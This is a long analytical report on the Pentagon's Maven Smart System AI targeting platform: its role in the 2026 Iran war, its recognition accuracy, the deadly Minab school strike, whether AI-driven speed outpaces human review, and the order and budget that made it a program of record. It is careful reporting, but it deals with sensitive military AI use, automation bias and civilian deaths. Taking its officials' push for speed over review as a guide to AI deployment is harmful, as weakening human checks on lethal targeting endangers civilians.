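CSIS calls the first day's total "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS does not say which campaign or year that limit applied to. The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises do not provide the baseline, because they compared the sizes of two targeting staffs rather than how many targets forces could strike. The NGA official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain was referring to the speed of targeting, not the number of targets.

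The pace of the campaign gives reason to doubt that MSS explains most of the first day's total. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 1,000 more over the next three, or roughly 330 a day. They struck the remaining 11,000 or so over 34 days, or about 320 a day. This is consistent with a CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor, of 300 to 500 targets a day once the pace had steadied after three weeks. Forces had MSS throughout, but they struck about three times as many targets on the first day as on an average later day.

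Caine offered a likely explanation when he called the attack "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". Staff had prepared a long list of targets before the war, and forces could strike much of it at once. Afterwards they had to rearm and to find and check more targets. MSS may well have helped prepare the list, but then the first day's total reflects months of work with the software, not what it can do in 24 hours. The later pace of about 320 a day better indicates how quickly the military could keep finding and striking targets with MSS. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the same force without it.

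The number of strikes also depends on weapons and on the enemy's defenses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of MSS. India TV reported that US forces launched roughly 900 missiles in the first 12 hours. A military with the same software and a tenth of the missiles could not have struck 1,000 targets in a day. To isolate the effect of MSS, the Pentagon would have to compare how many targets similar headquarters could prepare per day, to the same standard, with and without it.

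### How well Maven recognizes objects

The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in poor conditions. Military Times cited these figures in its coverage of the Iran war. They measure the computer vision that supplies MSS with detections, not the decisions people make with the platform.

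A percentage alone does not show how many images a test used, which objects were in them or what counted as an error. "60 percent correct" could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 vehicles in the images, or that 60 of every 100 boxes it drew were labeled correctly. The difference matters in a war because overlooking vehicles lets some targets escape, while mislabeling them may lead someone to attack the wrong thing.

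The figures also compare the software with analysts working separately, whereas in MSS the analysts are supposed to check the software. If 40 of every 100 boxes were wrong and an analyst caught 84 percent of those, about six wrong boxes would get through, so the analyst and the software together would do better than either alone. This assumes that the analyst examines each box as carefully as if the software had suggested nothing, which people often stop doing once they trust a tool.

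A test from 2024 is a poor guide to the software of 2026, since developers have had two years to retrain the models on more images. The Pentagon has refused to discuss Maven's performance in Iran, so there is no official figure from the war to compare with the test result. Officials have been more willing to discuss volume. The NGA's Frank Whitworth said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If the 2024 error rate still applied to each one, 400 of them would be wrong. The real number is probably lower, because a recommendation can draw on several kinds of evidence, but it can't be worked out from the speed alone.

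Even perfect recognition would not be enough to make a strike lawful, because software can correctly label a building without identifying who uses it. A missile can hit exactly the coordinates its crew entered and still kill the wrong people, as seems to have happened on the first morning of the war.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes on 28 February. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

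Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and gained bright paint and playgrounds. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

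The record stayed wrong even though at least one analyst had noticed the change. In a letter of 13 July, 25 senators summarized press reports on the investigation (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have turned from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years and never updated the database. In another U.S. Senate letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

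This history suggests the school was on the list long before the war. The provincial governor put the strike at 10:45 a.m., an hour after the campaign began, according to Amnesty International. That timing also fits a planned strike better than a strike on a target that software found that morning.

CNN added a more serious allegation in July. Three sources told the network that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's "target-development platform", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), so the allegation concerns officials' decisions rather than a software error. The platform may have been MSS, since Palantir's target-management software can warn users about aging intelligence, but the phrase could also describe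 other military systems.

### What the inquiries have found about AI

The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Senior officials received Central Command's findings in April, and the senators demanded a full copy by 20 July. One official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to investigate further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But another told CNN, as quoted by Crust News, that "there was no detailed analysis conducted." A Senate defense bill would withhold much of Hegseth's travel money until he hands over unredacted civilian-harm investigations, including the one on Minab, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV.

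Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before the midterm elections on 3 November. It does not seem to have come out in the days that followed.

Accounts conflict on what the investigators concluded about AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former military officials blamed people, not AI. Military Times, summarizing that story, wrote that the officials pointed to outdated, human-curated data fed into Maven. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, said the internal inquiry denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target.

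But according to Crust News, Bloomberg's October story said that the finished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an "overreliance on AI". This secondhand account of an unpublished document does not name Maven. The finding may still be compatible with the earlier ones, because overreliance is a fault in how people use a tool. Without the report's text, it is unclear whether planners, for example, trusted an AI summary of old intelligence or assumed that software would have caught any outdated site.

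The evidence for stale data is strong, since nearly every account includes it. The evidence against Maven is much weaker. At most, the former officials' account makes it the platform that received the bad data. None of these accounts describes Maven's computer vision mistaking the school for a military building, or a language model choosing the school as a target. The unconnected tool is more telling, because MSS can only show a commander what someone has connected to it. It would not show the person approving a strike an analyst's note stored in a separate system.

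On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US strikes on the school and on a sports facility were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States had launched an "indiscriminate attack". The mission also rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident. This is consistent with the stale-data explanation, because officers could have aimed at the building while wrongly believing that it was military.

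The mission considered that belief inexcusable. According to Crust News, it called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the old record in place "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) had made a narrower argument in March, which applies whether or not software was involved. She said that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the military had to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not.

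Minab may not be the only case. Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions. The Intercept disputes that Minab was the war's only such incident, and an official it interviewed spoke of "hundreds of cases for Iran". Another official said Central Command's ten-person team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk to one. With so few people investigating, a single open case is weak evidence that other strikes spared civilians. The shortage of investigators also means that nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for the campaign, with or without MSS.

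### Whether speed outruns review

Critics of AI-enabled targeting worry that software will propose targets faster than people can check them. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe the strain on the laws of war as structural, meaning it would persist even if nobody made a careless mistake. The law requires attackers to verify that a target is military, which takes time. If software proposes more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention. A person still approves every strike, but may do so without properly checking the target. Semafor, which blamed people for Minab, also warned that automation increases the possible volume of strikes and could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale".

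Officials reply that people decide every strike. CSIS supports them, writing that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, so software that gathers it for them should leave more time for judgment. But a commander can use the saved time either to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 favors speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Tom's Hardware.

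On average, US forces struck a target in Iran every 86 seconds on the first day and every four and a half minutes after the fourth day. This pace does not settle the argument, because the intervals do not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Several teams can work at once, and staff had prepared many of the targets long before the strikes.

Minab does not fully support either the critics or the officials. Staff had reviewed the site several times over the years, whereas critics usually describe an officer with seconds to decide. If they skipped a final check for expediency, the shortage of time was partly a choice. At an hour per target, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in one working week, and the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Officials reply that people approve the targets, but the people who approved this one had a record that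 was years out of date, so their approval did not protect the school.

Human review may also be shrinking earlier in the process. Tom's Hardware reports that Whitworth expected Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He said "no human hands" would take part in producing or distributing that product, and that he wanted to use it for more than targeting. A person could still decide whether to strike, but might be the first to critically examine the information behind the decision.

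The Pentagon could test the critics' claim with its own records. Palantir's target-management software logs every change to a target. If MSS is set up the same way, investigators could compare busy days with quiet ones by how long reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected and how many strikes later proved mistaken. The critics' case would be much weaker if review times and rejections held steady as the pace rose and mistakes did not become more common.

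The officials' claim needs a different test, because a log records that someone clicked "approve" but not whether that person could have recognized a bad target. In an exercise, organizers could hide schools, clinics and outdated records among the real targets and count how many the reviewers caught, first at a normal pace and then at triple that pace. They could repeat the test with a staff working without MSS. The 18th Airborne Corps could add it to its Scarlet Dragon exercises.

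## The order of 9 March 2026 and the reasons given for it

Feinberg signed the order on the tenth day of the war with Iran. One of his reasons was that program-of-record status would subject MSS to rigorous testing. The Pentagon has so far shown the public very little testing of the system. The department does not appear to have published the four-page memo. DefenseScoop obtained a copy, and reporters at Reuters and Bloomberg saw it, but their stories quote only parts and describe about six of its almost two dozen explicit directions to officials.

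### How the order took shape

Feinberg had already begun to consider the future of MSS by 14 August 2025. In a memo that day, he moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under Emil Michael's research and engineering office. He gave that office 120 days, until 12 December, to recommend what to do with MSS and Advana, another widely used data platform. The recommendation had to cover who should look after each platform, what its upkeep would cost and what authorities the upkeep would require, and when the platform would be fully operational, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*.

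The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) notes that Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. Some former officials saw it as a demotion. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said that moving an office away from the deputy secretary signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025). He also noted that Feinberg had not mentioned the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested its technology in the field. The March order partly addressed that concern by giving the CDAO full charge of software that every combatant command uses.

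Early in 2026 officials were working on a more ambitious plan. DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* described internal guidance for an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would have combined MSS with Edge Data Mesh, a CDAO project for sharing data among units in the field. The resulting "Enterprise C2 Suite" would have become the program of record. Feinberg's final order still moved MSS out of the NGA, but it made MSS itself the program and left the larger office for further study. This was quicker, and it probably also made Palantir's position safer, because managers of a government suite could have replaced MSS and kept the program, whereas MSS is Palantir's product.

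These earlier steps make it unlikely that either the war or the break with Anthropic gave Feinberg the idea, though both may have affected when he signed.

### The main instructions

The table lists the instructions that reporters have described in enough detail to identify an office or a date.

| Instruction | Office responsible | Reported deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Move the administration, oversight and support of MSS from the NGA to the CDAO's MSS Program Office | Undersecretariats for intelligence and security, and for research and engineering | 30 days for oversight (8 April) |
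| Take over security authorization for MSS from the NGA | Research and engineering | End of September |
| Move all MSS contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir | The Army manages the contracts from then on | End of September |
| Write a plan to speed up CJADC2 | Emil Michael, undersecretary for research and engineering | No date reported |
| Complete the change to a program of record | Several undersecretariats | End of September |

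The 30-day limit comes from a Reuters story, carried by Aaj News, that applies it only to oversight. DefenseScoop gives the end of September as the deadline for the directions as a whole. The CDAO may therefore have become responsible for MSS in April while NGA staff still did some of the daily work of running it.

The NGA would keep its own program, NGA Maven. Manson, who covered the memo for Bloomberg, told DefenseScoop that by her reading nothing would change there "in theory", but that she planned to check. The two programs would still depend on each other. MSS displays detections from the NGA's computer-vision models, so if a commander complained to the CDAO about a bad detection, the CDAO might need the NGA to fix it.

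An authorizing official decides whether the risk of running a system on a military network is acceptable, and MSS cannot operate on a network without that approval. The NGA had held this authority over both MSS and the commercial cloud infrastructure it runs on. Moving the authority to the research and engineering office could speed up new versions, since the program office would no longer have to wait for another agency. But Michael also supervises the CDAO, so his office would be responsible both for delivering the software quickly and for deciding whether it was secure enough to use. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that such a hurried transition had "probably" left a lot of security flaws, but did not identify any.

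The instruction on contracts changed less than some reports suggested, because Army offices had already signed both of the main MSS contracts. Bloomberg Government reported that the Army would manage all Maven contracts, and Reuters reported that it would handle future contracting with Palantir. The change was the move to the Army's 2025 enterprise agreement for Palantir's products. With every purchase under one agreement, officials could more easily see what the whole department was buying and bargain over the price, but they could not use the agreement to buy a competitor's software.

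Bloomberg reported that Feinberg also expected the department to quickly extend access to MSS at regional headquarters and on its networks. The people changing the program's management, security approval and contracts therefore had to add users at the same time.

### When a deadline may slip

Feinberg allowed for the risk that reorganizing the system during a war might disrupt it. If the research and engineering office finds that a task will "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter", it should make the "necessary adjustments to the timelines" on his behalf. For example, if a command was using a classified network to plan strikes in the week that the CDAO's new administrators were due to take it over, the office could postpone the handover without asking Feinberg.

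The exception covers only harm to users, so an office that is only behind on its paperwork does not qualify. But almost any hurried change to a working system carries some risk for its users, so officials could justify most delays this way. The published quotations include no requirement to announce a new date. Without an announcement, an outsider who saw a deadline pass could not tell whether officials had missed it or had moved it for a good reason.

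However, Michael's office could not postpone the separate budget line or the place in the five-year plan, because both depend on a calendar he does not control. Users might hardly notice a two-month delay in a handover, but a program that missed one budget request could wait a year for the next.

Emelia Probasco said the timeline "does feel aggressive" for a program that had grown so much so quickly. The exception makes the timeline more reasonable. It also means one office could move the 30 September target, at least for the tasks under its control.

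### The CJADC2 Acceleration Plan

Feinberg told Michael to prepare a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" for his immediate review. The CDAO's program office would run MSS until Feinberg approved the plan, but the order did not settle who would run it permanently. The plan had to "rationalize governance", which here meant sorting out who is in charge of the department's many efforts to link sensors, weapons and commanders.

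In April 2025, GAO found that the department still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them, according to CSIS. The services were duplicating one another's work, and the department had limited awareness of the lessons from earlier experiments. MSS could not solve these problems on its own. If the Army and the Navy each build a way to pass targets to a weapon, both systems may connect to MSS and still be unable to pass targets to each other.

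As a remedy, Feinberg proposed a Direct Reporting Program Manager, who would "oversee, rationalize, and accelerate CJADC2 efforts Department-wide". Michael had to assess the scope, feasibility and necessity of the post, so Feinberg had not yet decided to create it. A program manager normally answers to an acquisition executive, several levels below the department's leaders, but a direct-reporting manager skips those levels. The Pentagon has a similar post for drones. Its holder reports to the deputy secretary and is "the single joint integrator" for all unmanned and autonomous programs, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*.

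Such a manager could take a dispute between two services straight to someone with authority over both. That might help with the data-classification rules that CJADC2's leaders told GAO they had no power to change. The former senior defense official favored the idea but told DefenseScoop it would "all come down to execution". The official said it would provide accountability, "which seems to have been missing", and force officials to choose between competing priorities.

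Michael also had to consider moving MSS into "a potential CJADC2 Program Office as its permanent home". Feinberg had given him control of the CDAO in August 2025, and now wanted his opinion on an arrangement that might take away one of its most important programs. If the new manager reported to Feinberg, Michael would lose some of his own authority. He was therefore not a neutral judge of whether the post was necessary, though he might still have recommended it, and Feinberg could overrule him either way.

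The choice of which office runs MSS could also affect what the system is used for. The former official expected to watch how far the Pentagon turned it from a shared picture of the battlefield into a command-and-control platform, and said that a program of record could "in theory" be used that way. Much of that change had already happened in targeting, where users could order strikes through MSS. The new status does not in itself give anyone authority to attack, nor does it remove the need for human approval. But an office responsible for all of CJADC2 would have a reason to send many other kinds of orders through MSS too.

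No deadline for the plan is publicly known, and Maven's permanent home remained undecided for months. In August, a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

### Feinberg's reasons

Feinberg's broadest argument was that the department had to "invest now and with focus" in AI across the forces to keep its advantage in making decisions, and that AI-enabled decision-making should be the cornerstone of CJADC2. This supports spending on AI in general but does not explain why MSS needed to be a program of record.

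His more specific reasons concerned how the department managed the software. He said the new status would turn MSS "from a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability". Forces were already using the system every day in a major war, so "promising initiative" understated its role, but the phrase fairly described its management, because two agencies shared responsibility for it and it had no settled place in the five-year plan. He expected the new status to bring stable funding, simpler purchasing, rigorous testing and clear accountability.

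The department's public budget documents for 2027 repeat these reasons almost word for word and are the closest thing to an official published version of the memo's case. Feinberg wrote that the designation would "ensure use of" rigorous testing and evaluation standards, while the budget documents, as quoted by DefenseScoop, say that the funding will "establish" them. Feinberg also promised clear accountability for "performance, oversight, and management", but the budget version leaves out oversight. Officials may simply have shortened the text, but "establish" suggests that MSS did not yet have the testing standards that such a widely used system ought to have.

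Funding is the strongest of the reasons. Until 2026, each office that wanted MSS had to find money for its orders or rely on the CDAO to pay. A five-year plan lets a program office hire staff, reserve computing power and promise a command that its software will still be available in three years. Even before MSS had formal status, however, the department had planned to more than double spending from fiscal 2025 to 2026 on the budget program that pays for it. The status offered predictability, which is more useful to a headquarters about to abandon its older systems than to one only trying out a new tool.

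The argument that the order would improve accountability is also good, at least inside the Pentagon. When officials divided Maven in 2022, neither the NGA nor the CDAO would say who was responsible for governing its AI. With one program office, commanders would know whom to call about a failure and Feinberg would know whom to hold responsible. The parts of the memo that reporters have quoted don't address whether Congress or the public would learn of the failure.

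Testing is the least certain benefit, because program-of-record status does not determine what anyone will test. NGA Maven had the same status for more than two years without a formal process for maintaining its AI. The published parts of Feinberg's memo set no accuracy requirement and do not name an independent tester. An evaluation could test whether MSS stays online without testing whether tired officers notice a school on a target list, and only the second test would address the worst failure of the Iran war.

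### Probasco's argument

Feinberg wrote about what the status would do for the program, but Probasco explained the order by the status's effect on outside organizations that control soldiers' courses, careers and equipment. She thought that MSS could have continued without the status, and that its purpose was to "send a signal to the services" about training and upkeep because somebody had to "light a fire" under them.

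If Feinberg had ordered the services to train people on MSS without changing its status, each service would have had to take money and instructors from something else for software that might lose its funding a year later. A place in the five-year plan makes that investment safer. The signal Probasco describes therefore works partly because of the stable funding Feinberg promised.

The Army's actions suggest that she overstated the point. It held a course for future Maven trainers from 23 to 27 February, ending ten days before Feinberg signed the memo. The day after he signed, Stenson published an account of the Army's plans to add MSS to its training and education. Staff from the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence were leading this work with instructors from its Command and General Staff College. Mike Clowser, who leads the center's training plan for Maven, attributed the effort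 to demand, telling the U.S. Army that the software was "being fielded so fast" that training had to catch up. The National Guard Bureau was also teaching a class on MSS that month.

Army leaders may have known that the designation was coming, since officials had been discussing it for months. A week of lessons for trainers is also much less than a standard course and permanent posts. The evidence fits a milder version of Probasco's argument, in which a service starts training because a system is heavily used and keeps paying for that training because the system has formal status.

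Her warning about the drawbacks of program-of-record status is harder to test. She attributes MSS's growth to its loose structure and asks whether the change would "squash the innovation" that made it popular. If every change needed a revised requirements document and a scheduled test, the kind of fix that soldiers and developers worked out together in the Army's exercises might arrive after the operation had ended.

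Loose structure was only one reason for the growth. The 2024 contract allowed essentially unlimited users at five commands, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran gave headquarters urgent reasons to use the software. The number of active Maven users more than doubled in early 2025, over a year after the NGA's part of Maven had become a program of record. That count combines MSS with other tools, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that making one part of Maven a program of record had slowed the whole.

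Feinberg's promise of rigorous testing and Probasco's wish for quick changes conflict most directly over how much to check an update before releasing it to users. Too much checking delays useful repairs, but an update released with too little can expose a commander to errors that no user can see, such as vehicles that a new model has stopped detecting. The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, which was designed for frequent updates and which the NGA chose for its own program, partly addresses this problem. Reporters have not said whether Feinberg required it for MSS. A program office could avoid the delays Probasco fears by releasing a new map layer within days, while still requiring a full test for any model that affects which targets appear.

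She also thought Palantir had wanted the designation, which she imagined was "pretty good for business". The company's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that the benefits Feinberg promised have arrived, though it does not make his reasons wrong.

### How the combatant commands responded

In the weeks after the memo, DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether they had received it and whether the transition might disrupt their use of MSS. By April only two had given substantive answers, both positive.

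Northern Command, which defends North America, said it was already taking part in the planning and expected "no challenges or disruptions to current operations". It welcomed the long-term stability and dedicated resources, and hoped to use Maven more quickly and more widely. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world, said, "We do not have any concerns." It described Maven as one of several tools it uses, so a disruption might have affected it less than it would a command that relies on Maven for targeting.

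Special Operations Command and Space Command confirmed that they had received the memo but did not discuss its effects. Indo-Pacific Command said it had nothing to provide. Southern Command said that it does not comment on internal memos but that it remained committed to advanced technology. Central, European, Africa, Strategic and Cyber Commands referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer them, citing operational security.

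The former senior official found that explanation hard to accept, since Hegseth was posting videos of American strikes on Iran at the time. Some secrecy was reasonable, because an enemy would like to know when a headquarters is changing the administrators of its main targeting software. But the department could have said whether it had a fallback plan without giving a date or naming a network.

The commands' silence is not evidence of trouble, and the two positive answers are only weak evidence that the transition was going well. Northern Command described what it expected while planning was still under way. Central Command, which was using MSS to fight a war and had the most to lose if a handover went wrong, did not publicly say what it expected.

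## The 2027 budget request and what Congress has done with it

Northern Command welcomed Feinberg's order partly because it expected dedicated resources for MSS. The department asked Congress for those resources six weeks after he signed the order. Its 2027 request would raise annual funding for the budget program that covers MSS from about $240 million to more than $2 billion. Congress had not provided the money when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so the department started the year under a stopgap law.

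### AI in the 2026 and 2027 budgets

MSS was a small item in the 2026 budget. Officials said that year's request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and the AI behind them, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The department planned to spend about $240 million on the program that includes MSS. That is less than 2 percent of the $13.4 billion, which may not even include the program.

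The Department of War requests $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 in its *Overview* (2026) of the 2027 budget. It lists autonomous systems separately, at $54.0 billion, so the AI totals for the two years are not comparable. Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would go to putting existing AI into military systems and office work, and $2.2 billion to research on new techniques. MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which is meant to pass targeting data to weapons across the services, would together get $2.3 billion.

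That is 4 percent of the total. Excluding the computing infrastructure, the share is 18 percent, which better reflects how heavily the department relies on MSS compared with its other AI software and research.

### The parts that depend on a reconciliation bill

The $46 billion for computing is mandatory money, so it depends on a separate reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists two smaller AI items that need the same bill. One is $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. The other is $500 million for "pace-setting projects" meant to speed up the use of AI in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance.

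MSS is not on that list. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the comptroller's line-by-line table of research spending, lists $2,109.9 million for the line that appears to include MSS. Congress would provide all of it through the regular annual appropriations act.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones, appears in the same table and had a 2026 budget similar to the MSS line's, at $225.9 million. The department wants to give the group $54.6 billion for 2027, but all except $1 billion of that depends on the reconciliation bill. If the bill fails, the group will lose 98 percent of its request, while the MSS line will lose nothing directly.

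A shortage of secure computers could still limit MSS. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) includes $29.5 billion of mandatory procurement money, but no regular money, for the AI Arsenal, to build hardened data centers for highly classified information and fill them with processors. Without a reconciliation bill, the department might afford MSS licenses for many more people but not enough secure servers to run language models for them all.

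### What Mission Command Applications pays for

MSS is part of a program called Mission Command Applications, which serves the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau. The 2027 request would also extend access across the armed services. DefenseScoop found in the budget papers that the program's funding was more than $103 million in 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026, and that the request for 2027 is more than $2 billion. The department plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion each year from 2028 through 2031.

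The program almost certainly belongs to a larger line in the comptroller's table, "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities" (JADC2 is the older name for CJADC2). HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes that line as a CDAO-led effort to improve commanders' decision-making and make warfighting data easier to share. The line is also the only research line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense that matches the program in both subject and size. The table below compares the two.

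| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | JADC2 line, regular money | JADC2 line, reconciliation money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million planned | $413.2 million, in two parts | None |
| 2026 | More than $240 million planned | $293.6 million | $275.0 million |
| 2027 (request) | More than $2 billion | $2,109.9 million | None |
| 2028 to 2031, each year | More than $1.9 billion planned | | |

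Mission Command Applications would grow more than eightfold from 2026 to 2027. The whole budget line would grow about sevenfold in regular funding, but less than fourfold if the 2026 figure includes the $275 million that Congress provided through the 2025 reconciliation law. It is unclear how much of that $275 million was for MSS.

Officials attributed the 2027 increase to moving joint command and control "from rapidly deployed product to program of record". This is the clearest public link between Feinberg's order and the increase. It also suggests that he made the decision some time before he signed the memo, since budget planners could hardly have added almost $1.8 billion to a nearly finished request in six weeks.

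According to DefenseScoop, more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would go toward expanding access to MSS, as part of a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative. Another $60 million would fund a Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command center that runs in a web browser. MSS depends on cloud computing, so a small unit with a weak connection may be unable to use it. The virtual center would give such a unit at least a current picture of what is happening around it.

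That leaves more than $400 million for the program's other purposes. The program pays engineers to connect new data sources to MSS and turn paper procedures into digital ones, and it pays for the cloud computing the applications need. It also maintains a software pipeline that other companies can use to build applications and release them on MSS, and pays some of those companies to fill gaps in CJADC2. This split is approximate because officials described the $1.5 billion as an increase, and some of the existing budget presumably also goes to MSS.

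Palantir would therefore not receive all of the $2 billion, though probably most of it. The money for outside developers also helps Palantir indirectly. If another company releases a tool on MSS for planning fuel deliveries, a headquarters that comes to depend on it has another reason to keep the platform.

Testing is not among these purposes, although officials promised rigorous standards. The program office might pay for tests out of the engineering money. Elsewhere in the 2027 budget, the department promises resources to evaluate its AI tools in real time and drop models that perform badly. That would be a useful check on the language models in MSS, but the budget overview gives no amount for it.

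The eightfold increase also probably overstates the growth in the department's spending on MSS. In the roughly 16 months to September 2025, the department obligated about $363 million under its two main MSS contracts. Mission Command Applications had only $103 million for all of fiscal 2025, so much of the money for those orders probably came from other parts of the budget. If the program starts buying licenses that the services used to pay for, its budget will rise even without new users.

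### One year's money, not five

Some reports, including *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, a news story reposted on isstracker.pl, say the Pentagon is asking for the $2.3 billion "over the next five years", or about $460 million a year. That story compares the request with nearly $1.3 billion in funding for Maven-related work through 2029.

The comptroller's documents contradict this. The overview lists the $2.3 billion in the fiscal 2027 request, and the research table shows $2,109.9 million for the JADC2 line in that year alone. DefenseScoop's figures for later years also rule out the five-year reading, since the department plans to request more than $1.9 billion for 2028. The $1.3 billion in the comparison is the ceiling on the 2024 MSS contract, not funding.

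The Joint Fires Network has its own line of $10.1 million. That line and the JADC2 line total $2.12 billion, about $180 million less than the $2.3 billion in the overview. The rest may be in the budgets of the armed services or in the department's operating accounts. Even if none of that money is for MSS, the request for the JADC2 line, which includes MSS, is still about $2.1 billion for a single year.

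### The five-year sum and the contract ceiling

The plan for Mission Command Applications totals more than $9.6 billion from 2027 through 2031, with $2 billion in the first year and $1.9 billion in each of the next four. This is more than seven times the $1.275 billion ceiling of the main MSS contract.

The ceiling covers orders from Palantir between May 2024 and May 2029, whereas the five-year sum of $9.6 billion runs to September 2031 and includes cloud computing and other companies' work. About four-fifths of that sum is only a projection for later years.

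The department's $1.5 billion request for MSS in 2027 alone exceeds the entire ceiling of the 2024 contract. If most of the money is for Palantir licenses, officials could not have spent it under that contract without raising the limit again. Feinberg's instruction to move all MSS contracts to the Army's $10 billion enterprise agreement with Palantir removes that obstacle, though no official seems to have cited the size of the coming request as a reason for the move.

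Even the enterprise agreement may leave little money for other purchases. If MSS took three-quarters of the program's money every year, as it would in 2027, it would use about $7.2 billion of the agreement by 2031. That would leave the Army and every other office $2.8 billion for all of Palantir's other products until the agreement ends in 2035. The $7.2 billion is a rough upper estimate, since some of the money for expanding access to MSS may go to computing or training.

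Officials plan one large spending increase in 2027 and roughly constant spending after that, although the number of users has been growing fast. If that growth continues, the department will have to pay less per user, restrict access or ask for more than it has planned. The flat plan may help officials negotiate with Palantir, because they can tell the company that the budget will not grow with the number of users.

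### What the committees have done

In 2026, Congress gave the line $293.6 million of the $297.8 million the Department of War requested, according to the department's *Base for Reprogramming Actions*, which records how Congress changed each request. The $4.2 million difference came from a general reduction, linked to small-business research, that Congress applied to many lines.

Alpha-1, a neighboring AI line that includes work on preparing data for AI, did less well. Congress cut $61 million from it, citing "insufficient information," then added $20.7 million for projects of its own choosing. For the same reason, it made a more severe cut to Multi-Domain Joint Operations, removing $18 million of the $20.3 million requested.

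These cuts suggest Congress may also cut the 2027 request, which at $2.1 billion is seven times as large as the previous request of $298 million. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative or the Virtual Joint Operations Center, which together account for most of the new money. Committee staff receive more detail than reporters do, but they are likely to ask harder questions about this request than they did about the last one.

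The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 defense bill in late June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, MeriTalk reported. The bill totals $1.072 trillion, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. MeriTalk said the bill makes significant technology investments but expected a wider fight over the $350 billion that the administration wants through reconciliation.

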